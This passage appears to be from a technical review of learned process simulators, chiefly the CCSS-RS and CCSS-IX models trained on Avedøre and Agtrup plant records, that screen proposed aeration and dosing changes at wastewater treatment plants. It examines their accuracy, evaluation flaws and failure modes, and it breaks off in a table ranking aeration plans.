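# Safety Assurance of Learned Process Models That Screen Control Changes in Wastewater Treatment Plants

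## Treatment plants, learned models and the approval of control changes

Municipal wastewater treatment plants clean sewage mainly with bacteria, which operators control by adjusting the air supply, the flows between tanks and the doses of chemicals. A bad change can pollute a river or release a strong greenhouse gas hours later, so some plants are beginning to test proposed changes on a computer model first. One kind of model is a learned simulator, a program that engineers fit to the plant's own records to predict how the plant will respond to a sequence of future settings. If the predicted response stays within the limits, the change can go ahead. It is still an open question what must be shown about such a model before plants can rely on it to approve changes.

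Two 2026 papers by Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, from Aalborg University in Denmark, are central to this subject. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* presents a learned simulator called CCSS-RS. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* presents its successor, CCSS-IX, and adds checks that can withhold an approval. Both papers rely mainly on two years of records from Avedøre, a plant near Copenhagen that serves the equivalent of 350,000 people.

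### How an activated-sludge plant removes nitrogen

Most large plants use the activated-sludge process. Sewage first passes through a settling tank, where the heavy solids sink, and then enters tanks that hold a dense suspension of bacteria, the activated sludge. The bacteria eat the organic matter and convert the nitrogen. A second settling tank separates the sludge from the clean water. Pumps return most of the sludge to the bacterial tanks, and operators remove the surplus, a step called wasting. *Predictive Control of Wastewater Treatment Plants as Energy-Autonomous Water Resource Recovery Facilities* (Neto, Mulas and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical layout in which the surplus goes to an airless digester that turns part of it into biogas.

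Nitrogen removal takes two steps under opposite conditions. With air, nitrifying bacteria oxidise ammonium to nitrate:

NH₄⁺ + 2 O₂ → NO₃⁻ + 2 H⁺ + H₂O

Converting each gram of ammonium nitrogen to nitrate takes about 4.6 grams of oxygen, which is why the blowers are so large. Without air, other bacteria use the nitrate instead of oxygen to break down organic matter, and they release harmless nitrogen gas. Some plants provide the two conditions in separate tanks and pump nitrate-rich water back to the unaerated one. Others switch the air on and off in the same tank. Avedøre does this, changing phase every two to three hours.

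Operators have a handful of levers, and the plant answers them at very different speeds.

| Lever | What it does | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen setpoint | Sets the dissolved-oxygen level that a regulator holds by adjusting the air flow | Oxygen in minutes, ammonium over hours |
| Valves and recycle pumps | Share out air and water between tanks; carry nitrate back to the unaerated zone | Minutes to hours |
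| Carbon dosing | Feeds the bacteria that turn nitrate into nitrogen gas | Hours |
| Metal-salt dosing | Binds phosphate into solids that settle | Minutes to hours |
| Sludge wasting | Sets how long bacteria stay in the plant | Days to weeks |

According to Neto and colleagues, two automatic loops handle much of the routine control: one varies the air flow to hold oxygen at its setpoint, and the other varies the internal recycle to hold nitrate at its setpoint. A "control change" is therefore often just a new setpoint, and the loops adjust the air flow or recycle to reach it.

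At Avedøre, the sensors in the tank under study measure ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide, dissolved oxygen and suspended solids, mostly every two minutes. About 43% of the values are missing. In normal operation, ammonium ranges from 0.1 to 12 milligrams of nitrogen per litre and nitrate from 0.5 to 10, while the controller keeps dissolved oxygen between 0.5 and 2.0 milligrams per litre. None of these sensors measures the bacteria. Wärff (2023), in *Operational digital twins for water resource recovery facilities*, calls the concentration of nitrifiers in sludge nearly impossible to measure accurately.

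### Too little air, too much air

Aeration shows the hazard most clearly. Engineers usually describe the growth rate μ of nitrifying bacteria with a Monod equation, in which N is the ammonium concentration, O the oxygen concentration, and K marks the level at which growth runs at half speed:

μ = μmax × N/(KN + N) × O/(KO + O)

If KO is 0.4 milligrams per litre, for example, the oxygen term is 0.56 at an oxygen level of 0.5, 0.83 at a level of 2, and 0.91 at a level of 4. Raising the level from 0.5 to 2 speeds up nitrification by half. Doubling it again adds only 9% and takes a good deal of electricity, because oxygen dissolves more slowly as its level in the water rises. Surplus oxygen can also return with the recycled water and slow the airless step. Simethy and colleagues estimate that treatment plants use 1–3% of national electricity in industrialised countries. Aeration is usually the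 largest single load, so operators are always tempted to reduce it.

Trimming aeration too far lets ammonium pass through untreated, which may breach the discharge permit. Low oxygen also favours the formation of nitrous oxide, a by-product of nitrification and an intermediate in the airless step. According to the latest assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate-science panel, one tonne of nitrous oxide warms the planet as much as 273 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years. The older figure of 265, from the 2013 assessment, is still widely used, including in the CCSS-IX paper and on the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Nitrous Oxide Emissions*. UN rules for national inventories still require the 2013 values, according to EPA's *Understanding Global Warming Potentials*. The 3% difference does not affect any argument about control.

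A slower danger concerns the bacteria as a population. If b is their death rate and θ the sludge age (the average number of days that sludge stays in the plant), the number of nitrifiers X changes as

dX/dt = (μ − b − 1/θ) X

The nitrifier population can sustain itself only while its growth rate, μ, is at least the sum of its death rate, b, and the wasting rate, which is the inverse of the sludge age. If μ − b is 0.2 per day, for illustration, any sludge age under five days washes the nitrifiers out. If a toxic discharge kills nine tenths of them in a plant with a sludge age of ten days, the survivors grow by a net 0.1 per day, and recovery takes ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 days. Because μ falls as oxygen falls, weeks of low aeration can cause the same loss without a toxic discharge.

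An operator who sees oxygen fall can restore the old setpoint within minutes, but no one can restore a month's growth of bacteria that quickly. The longest rollouts (simulated runs of a plan) in the CCSS-RS paper cover 1,000 steps, or about 33 hours. An approval based on them can account for the next morning's ammonium peak, but not for a decline in nitrifiers that appears three weeks later. A plant that lets a model approve changes in sludge wasting would therefore need a different model or a much longer horizon.

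### Mechanistic models, learned simulators and hybrids

Engineers have simulated treatment plants for decades with mechanistic models, which are equations for the biology, chemistry and flow. The standard ones are the Activated Sludge Models (ASM), which began with ASM1 in the mid-1980s and continued with ASM2, ASM2d and ASM3. Each model tracks the amounts of bacteria, food and nitrogen compounds with rate equations like the one above. Each also uses mass balances, so nitrogen that leaves one pool must enter another.

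Benchmark Simulation Model No. 2, or BSM2, combines such parts into a whole virtual plant: five reactors that run on ASM1, a ten-layer settler, a primary clarifier, sludge thickening and dewatering, and a digester with its own model. Neto and colleagues count 225 state variables in it, and in their set-up a controller has 14 inputs to adjust and 27 measurements to read. The benchmark comes with 609 days of influent data for the synthetic plant, at 15-minute intervals. Researchers use it to compare control strategies because, unlike in a real plant, they can run the same day under two different plans and see both outcomes. Those outcomes are still limited by what the model includes. Standard ASM1 has no equations for nitrous oxide, for instance, so anyone who wants to use BSM2 to assess a nitrous-oxide limit must add some.

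Researchers disagree somewhat about how much work a mechanistic model needs at a real plant. Simethy and colleagues stress the large number of parameters, the need for expert calibration and the mismatch between a model's assumptions and an actual plant. Wärff writes that calibration usually involves only a few parameters, because long experience has produced good default values for the others, and that users can therefore apply the models, with care, outside the calibration conditions. Extrapolation matters for screening because a new control plan is often worth testing precisely when the plant has not run that way before.

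A learned simulator is instead built from the records, without rate equations, and can pick up undocumented quirks of a plant. But it needs far more data, and Wärff warns of large errors once conditions leave the range of the training data. Purely empirical models also do not explicitly obey conservation laws, as Ghorbani Bam, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twin Applications in the Water Sector*, so nitrogen can vanish in such a model's simulations.

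Hybrid models fall between mechanistic and learned ones. In a serial hybrid, one model's output feeds the other, as when a neural network supplies a reaction rate to a set of mass balances. In a parallel hybrid, a learned part corrects the mechanistic model's errors. A third design is the emulator, or surrogate, a fast learned model that engineers train on the output of a mechanistic one. Emulators are easy to confuse with learned simulators because both may be neural networks, but they fail differently. Engineers can train an emulator on plans too reckless for any operator to try, because simulating them does no harm. At best, though, the emulator reproduces the mechanistic model, including its errors. A simulator trained on plant records learns from the real plant's behavior, but only under the plans that operators chose.

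CCSS-RS computes a 1,000-step rollout in about 1.2 seconds on an ordinary processor, so an engineer could compare 50 plans in a minute before a shift starts. Retraining on two years of data takes 6.5 minutes on one graphics card, so engineers could feasibly update the model after maintenance or a change of season. Wärff says computing time may be one of the largest bottlenecks for mechanistic models in live use. Simethy and colleagues did not run a calibrated ASM model alongside theirs, so the size of the speed gain at Avedøre is unknown.

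Many of these tools are called "digital twins", but *The transition of WRRF models to digital twin applications* (Torfs, Nicolai and colleagues, 2022) describes a lack of consensus about what the term covers. ("WRRF", short for water resource recovery facility, is the newer name for a treatment plant.) Wärff reports that Torfs and colleagues set three conditions for a twin: a physical plant exists, its data flow automatically to the model, and the model updates as new information arrives. In *Digital Twins for Wastewater Treatment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a twin also serves to adjust the plant's condition. Ghorbani Bam and colleagues likewise call a system a digital shadow, not a twin, if a person has to carry the model's results back to the plant. By their test, a model whose predictions an operator reads on a screen is not a twin, though it may meet all three of the conditions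 Wärff reports.

The two Aalborg papers also differ somewhat on what a digital twin is. The CCSS-IX paper describes digital twins as learned simulators of plant dynamics. The CCSS-RS paper more cautiously describes its simulator as usable as a component of a twin, but not as a deployed twin. The cautious description fits the evidence in both papers, which comes from stored records and simulations. It is simplest to reserve "digital twin" for a model of a particular plant that is kept up to date with live data, and to treat the question of who may act on its output separately.

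### The screening task

Simethy and colleagues sort a plant's variables into three groups. The states x are what the model must predict: at Avedøre, the five sensor readings listed above. The controls u are what operators set, such as valve positions and the oxygen setpoint. The disturbances w come from outside the operators' plan, such as the flow of incoming sewage and its temperature. With T as the present moment and H as the horizon, the simulator has to estimate

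p( x from T+1 to T+H | history up to T, u from T+1 to T+H, w from T+1 to T+H )

The task is to predict how the water in the tank will change, given the plant's recent history, the exact actions the operators plan to take, and a forecast of the inflow. CCSS-RS uses the last 512 readings as the history. The paper equates these with eight to ten hours, but if 1,000 steps last 33 hours, 512 readings span about 17 hours.

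Ordinary forecasting does not specify the future controls. A model may predict tomorrow's ammonium well by assuming that operators will act as they usually do, because they often will. That assumption does not help with screening, where the model must predict what happens if operators depart from their usual practice, and its prediction must change when u changes. A model can therefore be good at one task and poor at the other, even if the two tasks share a network design and an error score.

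The w term also causes some practical problems. In their what-if studies, Simethy and colleagues supplied the disturbances that the plant later recorded, whereas an operator on shift has only a forecast, and storms are hard to forecast. The disturbances in w can also depend on u. The Avedøre model treats blower airflow as a disturbance, but in the plant a new oxygen setpoint changes the airflow. Someone who edits the setpoint and leaves w alone gives the model a combination that the plant would rarely produce.

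### Approval and its four results

A prediction becomes a verdict through a threshold. The CCSS-IX paper defines the basic rule: for a predicted quantity ŷ, such as nitrous oxide, and a limit τ,

approve the plan if the highest value of ŷ between now and H is below τ.

This rule is easy to explain to an operator, but it can err even when the model is good on average. Suppose ammonium will spike to 6 milligrams per litre in either the second hour or the fourth, with equal chance, and otherwise stay at 2. The average of the two futures peaks at 4. If the limit is 5 and the model predicts this average perfectly, the rule will approve a plan that is certain to break the limit. CCSS-RS produces a range of possible values at each step, but the basic rule compares only one predicted curve with the limit. The limit itself is often a stand-in for the permit requirement, since permits commonly restrict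 daily or longer averages in the water that leaves the plant, while the Avedøre sensors are in one treatment tank.

Once the truth about a plan is known, a verdict on it has one of four results.

| | Plan approved | Plan refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan is safe** | Correct approval | Needless refusal |
| **Plan is unsafe** | False-safe approval | Correct refusal |

A false-safe approval is the more dangerous error, because the approved plan goes ahead and breaks a limit. A needless refusal mostly costs money, such as the electricity that a lower setpoint would have saved. It can also do harm, because the plant keeps its current settings, which may be unsafe if the refused plan was to add air before a storm. A model that refuses every plan makes no false-safe approvals but is useless, so an evaluation should report both kinds of error.

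It also has to give the denominator of the false-safe rate. Suppose a model wrongly approves 20% of unsafe plans and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. If operators submit 1,000 plans, of which 50 are unsafe, the model approves 865, and 10 of those (1.2%) are false-safe. If 500 of the 1,000 are unsafe, the same model approves 550, and 100 of those (18%) are false-safe. The rate rises because operators are proposing more ambitious plans, and a plant that installs a screening tool in order to run closer to its limits should expect to move towards the second case.

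### From shadow mode to automatic control

Torfs and colleagues list as an open question when a model's predictive power is acceptable for a digital twin. No single number can settle this, because the predictive power needed depends on which decisions may rest on the model's verdict.

In shadow mode, the screening software runs and logs its verdicts, but nobody at the plant acts on them. (The term is unrelated to the "digital shadow" above.) Since a wrong verdict does no damage, the software needs little proof beforehand. The log later serves as evidence of how often the model would have refused a plan and, for plans that operators carried out anyway, whether the predicted peak was right. Plans that nobody carried out have no recorded outcome to compare with the prediction. All the real-plant evidence for CCSS-IX comes from shadow mode, and Simethy and colleagues leave closed-loop use to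 future work.

An advisory model shows its prediction to the operator, who makes the decision. The CCSS-RS paper proposes this role for its simulator. Wärff's report found few published examples of working digital twins at treatment plants, and the one it presents was also an advisory tool. An evaluator needs to know how operators use the advice as well as how often the model is wrong. Only a trial with operators can measure whether they catch the model's mistakes or come to accept its approvals without checking them when they are busy.

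The consequences of a false-safe approval depend on how the gate uses the model's verdict. If the gate can only block plans, and an engineer still reviews every plan that passes, a false-safe approval leaves the plant at roughly the same risk as before, provided the engineer reviews as carefully as ever. If approval replaces the review, every unsafe plan the model approves is carried out. The evidence must then include an upper bound on how often this happens with the kinds of plans operators will actually submit. If n independent approvals include no unsafe plan, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so a claim of "under 1%" needs about 300 approvals with known outcomes and no failures.

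Under automatic control, the software also chooses the plan. In model predictive control, the usual method, an optimiser searches for the cheapest sequence of settings that keeps the predicted states within limits, applies the first step, then repeats the search with new measurements. Neto and colleagues ran such a controller for a simulated year on BSM2, where it had to meet changing water-quality targets while biogas covered the plant's energy costs. Wärff describes many such studies in simulation but few at real plants. An error rate measured on operators' proposals does not apply to automatic control, because the optimiser tries many plans and keeps those that look cheap and just within limits. Some of those plans will look safe only because the model is wrong about them.

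## How well learned models predict plant records

The obvious first test of a learned simulator is to hold back part of a plant's records and see how well the model predicts them. The tester gives the model the history up to some moment and the controls the plant used afterward, runs it forward, and compares its predictions with the sensor readings. Simethy and colleagues tested CCSS-RS this way on 10,000 stretches of the Avedøre records, each 1,000 steps long.

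### The Avedøre records

The records run from June 2022 to June 2024 and cover 16 variables from one tank, including six valve and setpoint signals. Nitrous oxide is hard to model because it stays near zero about 35% of the time and then spikes. Some valve signals have gaps of up to 21 days.

Simethy and colleagues count 906,815 time steps at intervals of 1 to 20 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with the dataset's page, *Time Series Dataset for Modeling and Forecasting of N2O in Wastewater Treatment* (Hansen, Rani and colleagues, 2024), which gives a sample interval of two minutes, or about 526,000 rows over two years. If a complete two-minute record were spread over 906,815 rows, 42% of them would be empty, and the CCSS-IX paper reports that 42.6% of values are missing for each of the five sensors. Many of the gaps may therefore be blank rows created by merging signals with different time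 stamps, although the CCSS-RS paper's figure of 57% missing for nitrous oxide does not quite fit this explanation. The cause of the gaps matters because a model that handles blank rows may still not handle a dead sensor.

The sensor readings are also imperfect. *Exploring data quality and seasonal variations of N2O in wastewater treatment* (Hansen, Stentoft and colleagues, 2024) compared four Danish plants, including Avedøre, and found that data quality varied substantially between them. The plants' nitrous-oxide sensor is accurate to within 5% only when the temperature is within 3°C of its calibration temperature, so it needs recalibrating about every two months. The plants' records also lacked notes on when a sensor's range or behavior had changed. An unknown share of any model's measured error is therefore sensor error.

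### How CCSS-RS makes a prediction

CCSS-RS first compresses its 512-step history into a starting state for the tank. For each variable, it reads the latest value, a flag for whether the sensor reported at that step, the time since the last report, and the recent rate of change, so engineers do not need to fill gaps with invented readings. The starting state has four parts, which the designers intended for fast responses, slow biological build-up, links between variables, and the lasting effect of earlier control settings.

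The model then moves this state forward step by step. Each part h follows the rule

h(t) = a(t) × h(t−1) + b(t), with a(t) = exp(−λ Δt)

Here Δt is the time since the previous step, λ is a learned decay rate, and b(t) is the new input. The old state fades more when the gap between steps is longer. The planned controls and expected disturbances enter only at this stage, in a separate stream, and the model learns how strongly each one should affect the fast part of the state. Many forecasting models mix controls with past measurements in one input, but the designers kept them separate so that a planned setpoint would drive the rollout directly.

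Because the tank behaves differently with the air on and off, CCSS-RS has three sub-models, or "experts", and a router that blends them. The router is biased toward staying in the same regime from one step to the next, which prevents it from switching rapidly back and forth.

CCSS-RS represents the range of possible values at each step with a Student's t-distribution, which gives extreme readings more probability than a normal distribution does. For nitrous oxide, it adds a "hurdle" that first estimates the chance that the reading is zero, then a distribution for the values above zero.

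One part of the training concerns consistency. If Φ is the model's rule for moving a state x forward in time, a true differential equation would satisfy

Φ(x, 0 → t₁+t₂) = Φ( Φ(x, 0 → t₁), t₁ → t₁+t₂ )

A rollout should give the same result whether it runs without interruption or stops halfway and restarts from the predicted state, but learned models can violate this. In about one training batch in ten, the training software runs the rollout both ways and penalises any difference.

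Training also weights errors by 0.2 + 2(t/H)², so an error at the end of the horizon counts eleven times as much as one at the start. This weighting suits a model built for long rollouts, but an operator who is mainly worried about an ammonium peak two hours after a change might prefer different weights.

### The held-out test

Simethy and colleagues trained the model on the first 70% of the time steps and tested it on the last 30%. Because the steps are at least a minute apart, the training data must span more than 14 months, which leaves at most nine and a half months for testing. The training data therefore include every season, but the test data cover less than a full year.

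Over 1,000 steps, CCSS-RS had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.696. RMSE measures the typical size of errors, giving extra weight to large ones. The external baselines were two Neural CDEs, networks that learn a differential equation driven by irregularly timed inputs. The larger scored 1.155 and the smaller 1.279, so CCSS-RS's error was 40–46% lower. But these baselines were weak. In the two examples that Simethy and colleagues plot, both Neural CDEs produce almost flat lines for all five variables, while CCSS-RS follows the oxygen cycles and a six-hour fall in ammonium from about 10 to 2 milligrams per litre.

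The number of test windows also overstates the strength of the evidence. The 270,532 candidate windows start one step apart, so neighbouring windows share 999 of their 1,000 steps. The whole test period fits only about 272 non-overlapping windows. Simethy and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling the windows and found them "negligibly narrow", but their resampling treats overlapping windows as independent trials.

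Only 11,839 of the candidate windows, or 4.4%, were usable, because the test required complete sensor readings throughout the rollout. This requirement is reasonable, since calculating an error requires a reading to compare with the prediction. But Simethy and colleagues also report that gaps in the data are correlated with the phases of the process, so the complete windows may not be typical of the plant's operation. The published error is therefore weak evidence of how well the model predicts the other 95.6%.

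### Accuracy by variable

| Variable | RMSE over 1,000 steps | Usual range | Met the "useful horizon" criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium | 0.82 mg N/L | 0.1–12 | Yes, for all 1,000 steps |
| Nitrate | 1.00 mg N/L | 0.5–10 | Yes, for all 1,000 steps |
| Dissolved oxygen | 0.27 mg/L | 0.5–2.0 | Yes, for all 1,000 steps |
| Nitrous oxide | 0.14 mg N/L | 0–2 | No |
| Suspended solids | 0.54 (no unit given) | not given | No |

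The last column comes from a separate test on 64 windows. Simethy and colleagues defined the useful horizon as the longest horizon at which the model beats persistence (a forecast that repeats the last known value) and keeps its error within one unit on the normalised scale used in training. Ammonium, nitrate and oxygen passed for the full 33 hours, while nitrous oxide and suspended solids failed.

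Persistence is fairly easy to beat in a tank that cycles every few hours. If readings far apart in time are uncorrelated and have standard deviation σ, persistence, which repeats the earlier reading, has an RMSE of √2 σ, while always predicting the average gives σ. A model could therefore beat persistence by 29% without predicting any of the ups and downs. So beating persistence is a modest achievement, and failing to beat it on nitrous oxide is serious, because the CCSS-IX paper uses the nitrous oxide limit for its main test of unsafe approvals.

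The overall score barely reflects this failure. Ammonium and nitrate account for 81% of the sum of the squares of the five errors in the table, and nitrous oxide accounts for 1%. A model could double its error on nitrous oxide and hardly change the overall score.

Even a separate RMSE for nitrous oxide can mislead. Simethy and colleagues also trained a simplified version, CCSS-G, with normal distributions and no hurdle. It predicted almost no nitrous oxide at any time, yet its RMSE was 0.10, better than the 0.14 of CCSS-RS, because most readings are low. The problem was visible in its probability scores. A gate that relied on CCSS-G would approve nearly every plan, including those that cause a spike. How often the model misses a peak above the limit would be more informative for screening, but the CCSS-RS paper does not report this.

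Simethy and colleagues argue that an ammonium error of about 0.8 on a range of 12 is small enough to tell clearly different plans apart. That is fair for ranking plans, but a gate has to accept or reject plans near the limit. If the limit were 5 milligrams per litre, the model predicted a peak of 4.5, and errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.82, there would be about a 27% chance that the true value at that moment exceeded the limit. Errors at peaks could well be larger than average.

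### Longer horizons, removed parts and lost sensors

The error of CCSS-RS grows fairly slowly with the horizon. On 5,000 windows, its RMSE rose 33%, from 0.496 over 100 steps to 0.661 over 1,000. The RMSE of CCSS-SR, a simplified version without regime switching, rose from 0.630 to 0.969. (The paper's text gives the gap between the two as 2.9% over 100 steps and 9.3% over 1,000, but these RMSE figures imply gaps of 27% and 47%.) Shortening the horizon from 1,000 steps to 100, a little over three hours, makes the error of CCSS-RS only a quarter lower.

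Simethy and colleagues tested the parts of the design by removing them one at a time and retraining each version three times. The error over 1,000 steps rose by 5.2% without regime switching, 11.0% without the direct effect of controls and disturbances, and 11.7% without the penalty for inconsistent rollouts. The 5.2% increase is small enough that random variation in training could explain some of it. At 100 steps the differences were negligible, so a developer who tested only short rollouts would have seen no reason to keep any of these parts.

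The sensor-outage test used the same 64 windows as the useful-horizon test. The researchers blanked out the most recent sensor history before each rollout and measured how much the error grew.

| Simulated outage | Increase in RMSE |
|---|---|
| Ammonium, last 60 steps (about 2 hours) | Ammonium 2.2%, nitrate 1.6% |
| Ammonium and oxygen, last 180 steps (6 hours) | Ammonium 5.1%, nitrous oxide 1.7% |
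| Ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen, last 360 steps (12 hours) | Nitrate 9.6%, ammonium 6.3%, nitrous oxide 3.6%, oxygen 2.8% |

Losing four sensors for 12 hours raises no error by more than 10%, which is encouraging. It may also mean that the model makes little use of recent readings and gets most of its information from the recorded controls, phases and airflow it receives for the period ahead. Averaging over 33 hours could hide a larger error in the first few hours. Blank readings are also the easiest sensor failure to handle, because the model receives a flag for them. The outage test did not include sensors that drift or stick, which send plausible numbers with no flag.

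### CCSS-IX and the luck of training

CCSS-IX keeps the outer framework of CCSS-RS but replaces its opaque experts with equations that an engineer can inspect. In one version the coefficients are fixed within each regime, and in the main version they vary with operating conditions. Such restrictions often reduce accuracy, so Simethy and colleagues trained each design ten times, each time with a different seed (the number that sets the random choices in training), and compared the results.

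The average RMSE was 0.644 for CCSS-RS, 0.646 for the fixed version of CCSS-IX and 0.650 for the main version. For the main version, the 95% confidence interval on the difference from CCSS-RS runs from 0.010 better to 0.024 worse, so the data are consistent with no loss of accuracy and also with a loss of nearly 4%. That is close enough for most purposes, and the readable equations seem to reduce accuracy only slightly.

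The variation between seeds matters more for a plant. With the fixed version, individual seeds ranged from 9% better than CCSS-RS to 17% worse, and with the main version from 6% better to 9% worse. Each seed was scored on only ten randomly drawn windows, so the spread reflects differences between windows as well as between trained copies. Simethy and colleagues conclude that anyone making accuracy claims on this benchmark should fix the seeds in advance.

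A plant, however, installs one trained copy, not the average of ten. The accuracy evidence for a gate should therefore come from testing that copy, and the plant would have to repeat the test every time it retrains the model.

### A second plant, and rollouts that failed

The CCSS-IX paper also covers Agtrup, a plant in Kolding, Denmark, that serves the equivalent of 125,000 people. The models predicted ammonium and phosphate there. The data consist of 525,600 samples taken every two minutes from August 2021 to August 2023 (Mohammadi, Rani and colleagues, 2024, *Wastewater Treatment Plant Data for Nutrient Removal System*).

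This record has no gaps because Mohammadi and colleagues replaced missing, negative and poor-quality readings with the last good value. Simethy and colleagues treat it as complete, so they use it to compare their models with standard ones that need regular data. Hansen and colleagues warn that filling in readings this way can make a changing process look stable, and the CCSS-RS paper rejects the practice for Avedøre because it creates false confidence. Where filled stretches fall inside the test windows, the models are compared with repeated values instead of actual measurements.

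Over four seeds, with ten windows each, the two CCSS models performed about equally well.

| RMSE at Agtrup | CCSS-RS | CCSS-IX | LSTM | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium | 0.593 | 0.608 | 1.174 | 1.443 |
| Phosphate | 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.553 | 0.713 |

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a standard neural network for sequences, and S5 is a newer design for long sequences. The phosphate readings have a standard deviation of 0.70, so the CCSS models explain a good part of the variation. The comparison with the LSTM and S5 is less convincing. The paper describes the models as matched in size, but the CCSS models have 6.9 million parameters and the others have 1.1 to 1.2 million. S5 also did worse than a constant guess, which suggests a poor set-up as much as a poor design.

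The most important result from Agtrup is that CCSS-RS, with one of the four seeds, diverged on five of its ten windows. Its values ran out of control, leaving no usable prediction. Simethy and colleagues left these windows out of the averages and acknowledge that this makes CCSS-RS look better, since the missing windows were the harder ones. They suspect that CCSS-IX is more stable because its equations limit how far the state can move in one step. CCSS-IX completed all 40 of its rollouts, but with so few trials its true failure rate could still be around 7%. CCSS-IX also diverged in exploratory tests on industrial batch processes, where the quantities differ greatly in scale.

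A divergence is at least easy to detect, but the gate's software must be written to refuse the plan when one occurs. Some common routines for finding the highest value in a series skip invalid entries, so a gate that uses one could approve a plan based only on the few steps that produced valid numbers.

The Agtrup results also do not show that a model trained at one plant works at another, because the researchers trained a new model on each plant's own data and never applied the Avedøre model to Agtrup. There is little evidence of such transfer. *Helix-FNO* (2026), which presents a fast emulator of a mechanistic model, includes a table of errors at an original and a new plant, but the caption labels the values "illustrative", so they cannot count as measurements. In that table, the ammonium error rises from 3.1% at the original plant to 8.6% at the new one, then falls to 4.0% after adjustment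 on 32 samples. Transfer may be especially difficult for nitrous oxide. Hansen and colleagues found that its relationship with the other nitrogen readings changed over time at their four plants, with no clear pattern within or between plants.

### A change of season at Veas

A smaller study from Norway shows how a model can pass its checks and then fail a few weeks later. Bøhn, Eidnes and Jonassen (2025), in *Machine learning in wastewater treatment*, modelled a pilot reactor at Veas, the country's largest treatment plant. In the reactor, bacteria that live on clay pellets and feed on added methanol turn nitrate into nitrogen gas. The data covered five and a half months at ten-minute intervals. The researchers developed their models on data from autumn and early winter and tested them on the last fifth, from February. Mean water temperature differed by 4°C between the two periods.

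In the harder of two tasks, the models estimated the nitrate leaving the reactor without using any earlier measurements of it. The table gives the mean squared error on the validation data, which the researchers used during development, and on the February test.

| Model | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 1.96 | 6.80 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 2.67 | 6.17 |
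| Running mean of the nitrate readings | 3.79 | 4.42 |
| LSTM | 3.98 | 2.82 |
| ElasticNet (linear) | 4.18 | 4.25 |

The two models with the lowest validation errors performed worst, and even the running mean was more accurate. The running mean had an advantage, because it used nitrate readings that the models did not have. An engineer who chose a model by its validation error would have picked the convolutional network, whose error then more than tripled.

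Bøhn and colleagues write in their abstract that linear models generalise better to the test period, but their results support this only in part. The linear model beat the convolutional network and the decision trees in this task, and its error barely changed between the two periods. But the nonlinear LSTM had the lowest mean squared error on the test set in both tasks. In the easier task, forecasting nitrate up to an hour ahead from its own recent values, the LSTM scored 0.15, the linear model and XGBoost 0.23, and the convolutional network 0.24. The Veas results therefore do not justify the general conclusion that simple models are safer. The more useful finding is that validation on nearby weeks failed to predict which model would stay accurate in the test period.

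Along with the change in temperature, the bed of clay pellets shrank from 3 cubic metres to 1 as pellets floated out of the reactor, and no sensor tracked the loss. With fewer bacteria, the same inputs led to a different output. The Veas pilot had less than half a year of data, so its models could learn less about the seasons than those at Avedøre. But a full-scale plant can also change in ways that its sensors do not record, and then a model's earlier test results no longer show how well it predicts that plant.

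Mechanistic models can also predict poorly in some seasons. *Limitations of a biokinetic model to predict the seasonal variations* describes a model of the Amsterdam West plant, calibrated on a full year of data, that predicted nitrous-oxide emissions well in summer, autumn and winter but not in spring. A mechanistic simulator used in place of a learned one would still need to be tested in every season.

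Shorter horizons are easier to predict. Simethy and colleagues cite an LSTM that forecast nitrous oxide at a full-scale plant half an hour to six hours ahead and explained up to 98% of the variation. This is consistent with the failure of CCSS-RS on nitrous oxide over 33 hours, and it suggests that a plant might trust a model for the next hour but not for the next day. However, the result only covers forecasting and does not test whether the model can screen control changes.

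### What the records leave out

In all these tests, a low error on held-out records is good evidence that the model can reproduce the plant's behavior under its usual control, in the seasons and sensor conditions that the test included. A model that fails at this should be rejected. But each test window contains only the control plan that the plant carried out, so the tests cannot measure how well the model predicts the results of alternative plans.

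At Veas, a fault stopped the methanol dosing for four hours, so the bacteria ran short of food and nitrate rose sharply. The best model failed to predict the peak, although the same fault had occurred three times in its training data. Bøhn and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variation in dosing. For almost the whole period, an automatic formula had set the dose largely according to the incoming nitrate, so the data contained very little about what happens when the dose departs from the formula. Avedøre's control system also adjusts the process in response to ammonium, nitrate and oxygen, so its records may also contain little about setpoints outside the routine.

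## Why accurate predictions can still misjudge a control change

Simethy and colleagues also ran CCSS-RS on some plans that Avedøre never carried out. They took two windows from the test records, kept the recorded inflow, airflow and process phases, and changed one control at a time. The table shows how far each change moved the predicted ammonium away from the prediction for the recorded plan. (The paper gives no unit here, but its other ammonium figures are in milligrams of nitrogen per litre.)

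| Change to the recorded plan | Ammonium-transient window, step 300 | Same window, step 1,000 | Oxygen-cycling window, step 300 | Same window, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen setpoint +0.2 mg/L | +1.382 | +0.882 | +0.534 | +1.410 |
| Oxygen setpoint −0.2 mg/L | −1.070 | −1.865 | −1.731 | −2.326 |
| Valve opening +10 points | +0.065 | +0.028 | +0.033 | −0.020 |

Nitrifying bacteria need oxygen to convert ammonium, so a higher oxygen setpoint should normally lower ammonium. The model predicted the opposite in all eight setpoint results. The size of the predicted effect is also surprising, because under the Monod equation with a KO of 0.4, raising oxygen from 1.0 to 1.2 milligrams per litre speeds up nitrification by only 5%.

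CCSS-RS got the direction wrong in windows where it had reproduced the recorded outcome especially well. The researchers had picked each window from 1,000 candidates for that accuracy, so a poor fit to the records cannot explain the errors.

### A ranking that favours less air

In a third window, with frequent phase changes, Simethy and colleagues used the model to rank eight plans by a weighted score, where lower is better. The score combines mean ammonium (weight 0.40), high nitrous oxide (0.25), time outside the preferred oxygen range (0.20) and departure from the recorded plan (0.15).

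| Plan | Mean ammonium | Nitrous oxide, 95th percentile | Departure from recorded plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed setpoint | 0.176 | 0.058 | 0.290 | 0.150 |
| Setpoint −0.1 | 0.394 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.168 |
| Setpoint −0.2, first third only | 0.512 | 0.092 | 0.033 | 0.255 |
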